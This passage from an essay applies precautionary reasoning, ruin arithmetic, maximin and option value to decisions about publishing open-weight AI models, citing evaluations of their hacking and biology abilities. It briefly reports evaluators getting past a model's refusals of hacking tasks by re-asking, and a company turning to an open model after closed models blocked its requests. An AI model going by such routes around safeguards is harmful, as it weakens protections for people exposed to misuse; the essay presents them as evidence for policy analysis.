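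Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite harm, because they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin is total and permanent. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore want "scientific near-certainty" of safety before anyone takes such a risk, and they expect the people proposing it to supply the proof.

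If ruin counts as an infinite loss, then withholding a technology also has an infinite expected loss whenever it has even a tiny chance of ending civilisation, and a regulator can't compare the two options. It is more sensible to treat ruin as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities matter again. The gambler's problem remains, because finite losses can still bankrupt him.

Taleb and colleagues make a stronger point about uncertainty. They argue that unreliable predictive models are a reason for more caution when ruin is possible, whereas critics of AI forecasts say the numbers are too unreliable to justify restrictions. If testers know little about what an AI model can do, the truth may be much better or much worse than their best guess. A surprisingly good result brings some extra benefit, but a surprisingly bad one could cause ruin.

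### Small risks that people take many times

A very small risk of ruin can look reasonable if people consider only one decision. If p is the chance that a single release causes ruin, the chance of surviving that release is 1 − p. The chance of surviving n releases, if they are independent, is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them causes ruin is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

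| Number of releases | Chance of ruin if p is 0.01% | Chance of ruin if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

If each exposure to a risk carries the same nonzero probability of ruin, the probability of eventual ruin approaches certainty as the number of exposures grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

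The formula doesn't fit open models exactly because it treats releases as independent, and their risks may all depend on the same unknown, such as whether a language model can help an amateur make a pathogen at all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no open model can cause ruin and a 10 per cent chance that each release carries a 1 per cent risk. The average risk of one release is still 0.1 per cent. But the chance of ruin is about 6.3 per cent after 100 releases and 10 per cent after 1,000, rather than the 63 per cent the formula gives for 1,000, because it can't exceed the 10 per cent chance that such models are dangerous. Dependence can also raise the total risk, for instance if attackers combine several models into something more dangerous than any one of them.

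The formula also keeps p constant. If p started at 0.1 per cent and better defences halved it with each release, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2 per cent, however many models developers released. If p instead doubled after every ten releases because models were becoming more capable, the chance of ruin after 50 releases would be about 27 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at a constant p. Ruin is therefore certain in the long run only if defences fail to keep up with models.

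Not every upload counts as a new exposure, because a modified copy that gives attackers no new abilities adds almost no danger. If only twenty releases extend what attackers can do before defences catch up, and each carries a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin, the total risk is about 2 per cent. Ruin would be far from inevitable, but this would still be an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's lives.

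Years of open model releases without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is zero. If each release had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 releases safely. Taleb and colleagues call inferring safety from past survival the Russian roulette fallacy. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model if that model can do things that the earlier ones couldn't.

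### Whether one model could cause ruin

Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle when harm could spread through the whole system. They leave limited use of nuclear power to ordinary risk management because an accident damages one region and scientists have studied the danger extensively. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

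Like the crops, model weights can spread, and nobody can gather up the copies. But the copies do no damage until someone uses them, and how far the damage spreads depends on the use. The loss from a criminal's fraud stays with the victims, while a contagious pathogen made by a terrorist group would spread without further help. A model that gives real assistance in biology is therefore a better candidate for the principle than Heron, the imaginary model that finds faults in old software. An attack designed with Heron could also spread from computer to computer, and people could die when hospitals and power stations failed, but the survivors could rebuild the systems.

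Even a terrible pandemic might fall short of ruin. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and the survivors recovered. Taleb and colleagues don't clearly say whether such an event would count as ruin. Their summary applies the precautionary principle to "severe harm to the public domain", while their introduction reserves it for extreme cases such as human extinction. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would fit only the first description.

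A regulator might still have good reason to hold back a model that could cause such a pandemic. If publishing it had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, and it is hard to think of a benefit of early publication that would match this. But the expected loss is enough to justify that decision without the ruin argument, which adds most where the probability is tiny or unknown and the loss has no clear upper limit.

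The crops also show how easily people can misclassify a technology as a risk of ruin, since a technology can spread everywhere without having any credible way to cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues were confident that modified crops posed such a risk, and they argued that the possible benefit to hungry people didn't justify playing Russian roulette. Ten years later, Sunstein wrote that such crops and nuclear power "look badly out of date" as examples for worst-case reasoning.

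The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, has applied strong precaution to the release of model weights. In a letter to NTIA, MIRI (2024) argued that developers should publish weights only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm". It thought the models of the time probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones. Its main worry was that humans would lose control of powerful AI, which could end in extinction. A careful developer might prevent this with strong security, but once the weights are published, safety depends on the precautions taken by the least careful person with a copy.

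MIRI's standard is broader than that argument can support. Significant harm includes large frauds and ordinary cyberattacks, which are recoverable. The danger of extinction may justify demanding near-certainty that a model won't cause extinction, but it doesn't justify demanding the same for every serious harm. MIRI suggested a more workable test for misuse, in which evaluators try their hardest to get meaningful help from the model with a dangerous task. If they fail, the developer may have some confidence in the model, though MIRI warned that users might later discover better ways to bring out its abilities.

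MIRI also estimated in 2024 that open models were about two years behind closed ones. More recent estimates put the gap at months, which leaves less time to learn from closed models before similar weights become public.

### Jonas on gambling with other people's future

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar position without probability theory. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when a decision could affect the whole future of humanity, people should give predictions of disaster priority over predictions of success. One reason is that large undertakings can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right. A technological civilisation also can't tolerate mistakes as frequent as evolution's, because it makes large changes quickly while evolution proceeds by small ones.

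Jonas also argued that no one may stake the existence of humanity, because future generations cannot refuse the bet. He didn't object in general to putting other people's interests at risk, since nearly every action does so. He thought a leader may risk a nation's whole future to save it from destruction, but not to make it greater.

Most benefits of open weights are improvements of the kind that Jonas thought people could do without. Cheaper software and better support for neglected languages are valuable, but people can live decent lives while they wait. On his view, a developer may not accept a real chance of ruin for them. Jonas might permit a risky release if it were meant to prevent an equally grave disaster, for example if the best hope of stopping a deadly epidemic were to publish a biology model so that thousands of laboratories could retrain it on their own machines.

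He wanted to protect the human way of life as well as human survival, so people could cite him against a world in which one government or company controlled everyone through closed AI. His rule gives priority to the bad prediction, but it offers no guidance when there is a bad prediction for each choice.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher known for his work on climate change, tried to specify when a choice should be based on the worst possible outcome. In an example that Sunstein quotes from Gardiner's 2006 article, one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, you choose the second option. Sunstein points out that you might reasonably choose the first if you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

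Gardiner therefore limits the rule, using conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. He recommends maximin if

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- the people choosing care little for what they could gain above the minimum that caution guarantees
- the other options could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept
- the threats are realistic.

Suppose a company has trained a biology model that might help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, and a regulator is considering whether to keep the model behind an API for a year. The regulator has no reliable probabilities to use, because published forecasts disagree widely and none covers this model. A deadly pandemic is plainly unacceptable, but whether this release could realistically lead to one depends on how much more the model helps with the difficult laboratory steps than existing models do.

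The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. As with Heron, users who can work through the API lose little by waiting, and those who can't may use an older open model in the meantime. These losses are small for most users compared with a possible pandemic, so a year's delay comes fairly close to meeting the condition. A permanent ban on all capable open models doesn't, because outside scientists would lose the chance to examine them and whole countries would depend on a few suppliers. The guaranteed minimum would also be less secure, since a company can raise its prices or shut down its API.

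Sunstein objects that the rule is trivial when the condition holds, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions exclude the hard cases, in which caution means giving up a lot. Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that the person choosing can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

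*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner has found a central principle of precaution, and argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. This seems right about open-weight models, at least insofar as a developer can test a model, remove dangerous training data and delay publication without basing all three on one rule.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for worst-case reasoning than missing probabilities. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Suppose a release has a 99 per cent chance of a gain worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of a loss worth 500. Its expected value is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so weighing outcomes by their probabilities favours release. If a regulator weights the loss as if its chance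 were 3 per cent, the value becomes 9.7 − 15 = −5.3, which favours restraint. A large enough benefit would still reverse the result. The regulator has to defend the extra weight, and people will disagree about how much is reasonable.

### Where Sunstein accepts precaution

Sunstein, who criticized strong precaution as paralyzing, has also defended a version of it for the worst cases. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which supports special measures against catastrophic risks even when regulators can't assign reliable probabilities to those risks. He still wanted regulators to consider what the measures would cost.

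Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" as a general rule, since it is likely to make people worse off. But he lists four situations in which it may be attractive. First, the worst outcome may be quite probable. Second, it may be so bad that ordinary weighing already favours removing it despite its low probability. Third, the probabilities may have a "fat tail", by which he means that an extremely bad outcome is more likely than a merely bad one. Fourth, there may be no probabilities at all. According to its publisher, his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe* argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst outcome is disastrous enough.

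Sunstein later advises asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin requires a ban, but he thinks a regulator could reasonably accept the possible loss. If the worst outcome were a global pandemic, the same reasoning could support a ban.

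These exceptions fit his original criticism, because regulators must still consider the dangers of precaution. He includes among those dangers the loss of "miracles", enormous benefits whose probability is as uncertain as the catastrophe's. A cure for many cancers would be one, but it supports publishing weights only if researchers couldn't find it through controlled access to a closed model.

### Easily made nuclear weapons

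In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a civilisation discovered a technology that was very destructive and very easy to use. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

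Bostrom illustrated this with an alternative history of nuclear physics. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which governments can try to control. He imagined that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between sheets of glass. Even if most people never did it, a few would, and cities would be destroyed one after another. Before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody could have known whether nuclear weapons would be this easy to make.

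The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating globally. Bostrom counts the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or more than 1.2 billion people today, as devastation. Humanity might recover from that, so his threshold is lower than ruin.

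Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen knows of none today, but expects people to discover some eventually and thinks superintelligent AI would speed this up. Some people would already want to use them, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo showed in the 1980s and 1990s when it tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

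Open weights would make a recipe of this kind harder to contain. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, wants to kill as many people as possible. A company with a closed model can try to detect and refuse all of them. If it publishes the weights, it can't stop any of them from using the model, though most may lack the hardware, skill or materials to carry out an attack. A model that explains a procedure only an expert laboratory can carry out is not a recipe for ruin, but it becomes more like one as it guides amateurs through the parts that used to require experience.

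Whether a recipe leads to disaster also depends on the defences that exist when people find it. Nielsen notes that a pathogen may be deadly to one population and harmless to another that has immunity. This gives a developer a reason to delay release while governments prepare vaccines and laboratories improve their screening of DNA orders. Some dangers may have no defence, and for those a delay would not be enough.

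The argument also poses a problem for people who want to restrict weights, because if a dangerous recipe is easy enough, keeping one model closed only delays its discovery. Bostrom considered much more drastic protections, including surveillance of everyone and a strong global authority, but recognised that these could themselves lead to tyranny.

### When withholding could also end in catastrophe

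Simple uses of maximin compare a catastrophe from publishing a model's weights with a modest loss from withholding them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes disasters that could result from either the spread or the concentration of AI. Terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and open weights increase that danger. But a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and AI surveillance might help it establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

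Suppose a regulator assigns a number to each worst outcome, with −100 for a pandemic that destroys civilisation. The numbers below are invented, but only their order matters for maximin.

| What the regulator assumes | Worst outcome of releasing | Worst outcome of withholding | Choice under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding only delays benefits | −100 | −5 | Withhold |
| Withholding could lead to permanent tyranny, which is less bad than the pandemic | −100 | −80 | Withhold |
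| Withholding could lead to permanent tyranny, which is worse than the pandemic | −100 | −120 | Release |
| The pandemic is the worst possible outcome either way | −100 | −100 | No preference |

If withholding a model could lead to tyranny, maximin bases the decision entirely on whether tyranny or the pandemic is worse. It makes no difference whether the chance of tyranny is one in ten or one in a billion, provided the regulator accepts it as realistic. People who care most about survival will choose to withhold the model, since survivors may one day overthrow a tyrant. Others might think endless oppression would be worse than extinction, and maximin can't settle that disagreement.

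The last row may be the most realistic. If this company withholds its model, thieves may steal the weights or a foreign developer may publish something similar, so the pandemic is still possible. Publishing doesn't rule out tyranny either, because a government could use the same weights for surveillance or keep a stronger model for itself. If both disasters remain possible whatever the company does, maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice, and the regulator has to ask how much each choice changes the probability of each disaster.

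For a single release, those changes probably differ in size. Publishing a biology model that is well ahead of existing open models could immediately help people who want to make a pathogen, while keeping it closed for a year would add very little to the chance of tyranny. The ruin argument therefore supports the same kind of narrow, temporary precaution as Steel's consistency test does.

There are also ways to reduce both dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists, and they expect rival states to deter any bid for sole control by threatening to sabotage it. Power could then stay divided even with closed weights. But an attack on a rival's data centres could lead to war.

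### Invented catastrophes

If a possible catastrophe is enough to justify restraint, anyone can justify banning a technology by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. Someone could claim that publishing a small translation model will set off a chain of misunderstandings that ends in nuclear war, and someone else could claim the same about withholding it. Manson made this objection to the simplest catastrophe principle, since precautions could also conceivably lead to disaster.

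Taleb and colleagues reply to a version of the objection that uses the Loch Ness monster as its example. Nobody has proved that the monster doesn't exist, but they see no need to apply their principle, because the monster could harm only people near the lake. This reply doesn't cover invented catastrophes that would be global. To rule those out, a regulator needs some standard of evidence.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, collects several such standards. The philosopher Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner admits only realistic threats, and J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson describe a minimum below which a risk is too trivial to consider. Hopster adds that a threat must pass the minimum standard before its severity counts. Once it passes, a graver harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. Fears that 5G phone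 networks will damage people's health have no credible scientific basis, so they fail the minimum standard no matter how many victims are imagined.

It is hard to see how a regulator can call a threat realistic without knowing its probability. Hopster answers that the probability in these cases is unclear but not wholly unknown. Climate scientists may be able to put the chance of a disaster between 1 and 18 per cent but not narrow the range further. Similarly, tests may show that a biology model helps with some laboratory tasks, while people still disagree widely about whether a terrorist could succeed with it.

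Hopster would multiply the estimated chance of disaster by confidence in the evidence, as long as both concern the same realistic worst outcome. If tests imply a 1 per cent chance of disaster and the regulator is 80 per cent confident in them, the product is 0.8 per cent. But this leaves out the chance of disaster if the tests are wrong. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent. The total is then 0.8 × 1 per cent + 0.2 × 10 per cent = 2.8 per cent, so accounting for doubts about the tests raises the estimated risk above the original 1 per cent.

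A regulator also can't demand a complete account of how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen explains that people who find a plausible route to disaster have good reason not to publish it, and that a route humans can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. Critics can fairly respond that a secret or indescribable danger is impossible to check. When Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they gave reasons that other scientists could check, explaining which material could sustain a chain reaction and why it might make a bomb.

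For a model release, a company could confidentially show a detailed scenario to independent experts. The experts could test the steps that are safe to test, for example by measuring whether the model helps novices with harmless versions of the laboratory work. If it helped them much more than existing open models do, the regulator would have credible evidence of danger before anyone had built the weapon.

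## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

Nobody can recall published weights, so a company can choose whether to publish only while it waits. Economists have worked out how to value keeping such a choice. Their method covers ordinary losses as well as ruin, and it doesn't always favour waiting.

### Option value

*Option value* is the value of postponing an irreversible step until people know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

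Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem as a choice about a tract of land. In each of two periods the owner may preserve the land or develop it, and developed land can't return to its natural state. Nobody knows how much either use will be worth in the second period until that period begins. Only an owner who preserved the land in the first period can use that information, because she still has a choice to make.

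Analysts often miss this because they replace each uncertain benefit with its average and pick the option with the best average. Fisher admits to having done so himself. The correct method is to find the best choice in each possible future and then average the results of those choices. The option value is the difference between the two calculations:

option value = (average of the best results) − (best of the average results)

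The information the owner gains by waiting can't have negative value, since she is free to ignore it. Its value is zero if waiting teaches her nothing, or if nothing she might learn would change her decision.

This doesn't mean people should avoid every irreversible act. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way" (original article, quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*).

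In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It supports spending extra now to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible harm later, when people know more. He compares the expense to the price of a financial option, which gives an investor the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. How much to spend depends on how bad the harm could be and how much the regulator expects to learn. In his view, irreversibility alone doesn't justify the expense, because every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense.

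### A worked example

Suppose a company can publish a model's weights now or in six months. The weights bring benefits worth 10 for each six-month period they are public, and only two periods matter. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it at either time causes a loss of 150. If the company waits, it learns by the start of the second period whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe.

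- Releasing now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better by 4, even though it gives up the whole first period. A company that only checked whether the average benefits of immediate release exceeded the average losses would have released the model, because the average net benefit is 5.

The option value here is 9, because new information raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9. Without that information, a company that did not publish in the first period would do best never to publish, which is worth 0, because publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. Fisher and Hanemann corrected another economist for confusing option value with the net advantage of waiting over publishing immediately, which is 4 here and can be negative. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent, publishing immediately would be worth 12.5 and waiting only 9.5,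 so the company should publish immediately even though the option value would still be positive.

Immediate release and waiting are equally good when the chance of danger is about 7 per cent. Above about 13 per cent, immediate release has a negative expected value, so even a calculation that ignores the option to wait would reject it. Option value therefore changes the decision only when the chance is between those figures, a narrow range for a company that can't estimate the chance to within a few percentage points.

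The result also depends on what the company can learn and whether it can act on it.

| Assumption | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth, and nobody can recall the weights | 5 | 9 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Waiting reveals half of all dangerous models | 5 | 2 |
| The company can recall the model before it does harm | 19 | 9 |

If the company could recall the model, it would collect 10 in the first period and then continue only if the model was safe, which adds 9, for a total of 19. A company offering a closed model is roughly in this position, as long as it notices the danger in time. Being unable to recall the weights accounts for the difference between 19 and 5. This difference also explains why someone could consistently favour launching a closed model at once but waiting to publish its weights.

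In the row where tests find half of all dangerous models, waiting is worse than releasing immediately, because the company loses six months of benefits and still publishes the dangerous models that the tests miss. Even with no false alarms, the tests would have to find more than 71 per cent of dangerous models for the six-month delay to be better than immediate release.

Nobody has reliable figures for a real model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* roughly estimates that open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like Covid. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the essay says the ordinary benefits of open weights are probably smaller. It still concludes that releasing such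 models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to make later, more dangerous AI systems safer. Readers who doubt this research benefit could accept the essay's other estimates and reach the opposite conclusion.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long people can learn from the closed ones first. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open model's score on a test and finding when closed models first reached it.

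Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general capability and collects its findings over time in *Open-weight models*. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported an early estimate of that gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and let them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, ran its own tests on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

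Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka scored models from 2024 to 2026 on a single fixed index.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
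|---|---|---|
| TIME, November 2024 | General capability | About a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 in general, and at hacking | 6 months, and 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
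| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| HeadTopics, December 2026 | General capability | 2 to 6 months |

Most estimates of the gap since late 2025 fall between two and seven months, but they show no steady trend. AISI thought the gap in hacking had narrowed, because its internal tests had put it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch's later estimate, for a stronger model, is near the top of AISI's new range. How the gap is measured can matter more than when. According to TIME, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release, yet Raschka's method puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the closed models of its time.

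A short lag in test scores also doesn't mean that every criminal gets the ability within months, because the best open models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the general index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. An organised gang can rent the hardware, so the short estimates fit it fairly well, but a lone amateur with a home computer will probably have to wait longer.

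### What people can learn in those months

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible decision. Under *independent learning*, people can get the information without taking the step. For example, biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses while the forest is still standing. Under *dependent learning*, only taking the step provides the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Option value favours waiting under independent learning, while dependent learning strengthens the case for going ahead at least in part.

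Much of what a company needs to know about a model's dangers is independent in this sense. Its testers can try a private copy that doesn't refuse requests. The company will also learn from a closed version how people try to misuse the model, which tricks get past the refusals, and how much hospitals and software firms benefit from using it for defence.

A company learns less from closed deployment about what people will do without safeguards. If a content filter blocks a would-be attacker's request, the company learns that he asked but not whether the answer would have helped him. After publication, even the refusals that remain may be easy to get past. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI overcame the refusal by asking again a few times. The company has to release the weights to find out what outsiders achieve by retraining them, which makes this dependent learning.

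AISI tested models on simulated networks with no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be more capable than their scores suggest. A company that waited four months and repeated these tests would have more data but might still not know whether it was safe to release its model.

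The months of delay can be useful even if nobody learns whether the model is dangerous, because defenders can prepare. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a window in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. In April 2026, two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. If GLM-5.3, released in August, lagged by six to seven months, it was level with the closed models of early 2026, before those jumps. Defenders therefore still seemed to have some time in October, though perhaps only weeks or months.

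A delay yields information only if someone uses the time to look for it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing. The reasons for the delay have been shifting from safety review to business. A company that waits four months to sell API access may learn something about safety, but the value of waiting in the worked example applies only if the company investigates the danger and is prepared to act on what it finds.

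### Rival releases and the unilateralist's curse

So far the example has assumed that no one else publishes a similar model. Suppose instead that a rival will publish an equivalent now with probability *r*, whatever the company does. If the rival publishes, the company's decision makes no difference, because the world gets the same benefits and danger either way. The advantage of waiting therefore falls from 4 to 4(1 − *r*). If waiting also costs the company 1, for example in lost customers, waiting is worthwhile only if 4(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, so *r* must be below 0.75.

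The leading open developer in general capability may have an equivalent rival within weeks. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Z.AI published GLM-5 fifteen days later. The models scored 148.2 and 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores.

But the relevant *r* is the one for the dangerous ability, where models can differ more. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Z.AI's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the next version more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws. Holding back a model with such a lead could make a real difference for some months, even if rivals soon match it at writing essays or ordinary code.

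The rival argument can also become self-fulfilling. If five companies each think that one of the others will probably publish, all five may publish, even though each would have preferred everyone to wait. A rule that covered all five would restore most of the value of waiting, because it would lower *r* for each company. A rule that covered only one company, or one country's companies, would restore much less of that value.

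The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in 2016, which they called the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides whether it is a good idea. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably see this and hold back. But the harm occurs if even one of them goes ahead, and that person is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

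Suppose a certain kind of release would do more harm than good, and each developer able to make it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one developer, the chance of a mistaken release is 10 per cent. With five developers whose errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and with ten it is 65 per cent. The risk rises because more developers could make the mistake, even though none of them has become more reckless. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to open.

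From the outside, the launch of GLM-5.3 looks like a case of this. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI sells closed models and Z.AI gains users by publishing open ones, so each has a commercial reason for its opinion, and their disagreement doesn't show that Z.AI made a mistake.

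Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this situation should share what they know, give extra weight to the fact that others have held back, or let the group decide. In the five-developer example, requiring three of the five to approve a release would reduce the chance of a mistaken one to less than 1 per cent. Giving each developer a veto would be worse, because a single mistaken developer could then block a beneficial release. If each has a 10 per cent chance of thinking such a release harmful, at least one will block it 41 per cent of the time.

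Other companies' restraint is also less reliable evidence of danger than it sounds. A company that earns its money from a closed model has little reason to publish the weights even if it considers them harmless. Developers also often rely on the same tests, so if the tests miss a danger, all the developers may miss it, and a vote among them won't help. For models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* calls publication a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, makes the decision. It takes this position even though it says such releases are probably beneficial overall.

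### When withholding is irreversible too

Supporters of open weights can reply that waiting also has permanent effects, such as deaths in an attack that the model would have helped a hospital prevent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the general point in its discussion of option value that both costs and lost benefits can be irreversible. Sunstein accepts this too. A country that spends heavily on cutting emissions can't get the money back if climate change turns out milder than expected.

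The worked example already includes one such loss, because the benefits forgone in the first period are never recovered. Other permanent losses would reduce the value of waiting further. If they total 3, waiting is worth 6 and still beats immediate release, but if they total 5, the company should publish now. Irreversible losses therefore belong on both sides of the calculation, and the objection doesn't establish which are larger.

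The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example of what defenders could lose. The company first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to an open GLM model, according to @IT. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and quotes the head of Hugging Face as saying that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replied that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The episode is evidence that API access isn't always a substitute for having the weights. It is weaker evidence against delaying a new model, since GLM-5.2 was already public.

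Market lock-in is harder to assess. If businesses build their products on one company's closed model while open releases are delayed, they may find it too expensive to switch later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed providers took 96 per cent of model revenue between May and September 2025. But Chinese models, many of which are open, grew from 4.5 per cent of businesses' use there at the start of 2025 to 63 per cent in early July 2026, as @IT reports. Customers who can switch that quickly aren't locked in, but OpenRouter exists to make switching easy. A bank that has trained its staff on one company's system may find it much harder to switch.

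Open models also put downward pressure on prices. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* summarises a Mozilla report on this. The price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to July 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, credits them with much of the fall, but other causes surely contributed. Holding back one new model for six months wouldn't undo the competition from models already available, though a long ban on all capable open models might.

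Companies can sometimes preserve the benefits of publishing a model without publishing it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* bases much of its case for publication on safety research, but argues that this benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. A commenter on the essay found little sign that safety researchers were using the largest open models, because most worked with smaller ones. If that is still true, a company could publish a small model now and keep the large one closed while it investigates, and much of the research would go ahead.

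### Staged release and the Collingridge dilemma

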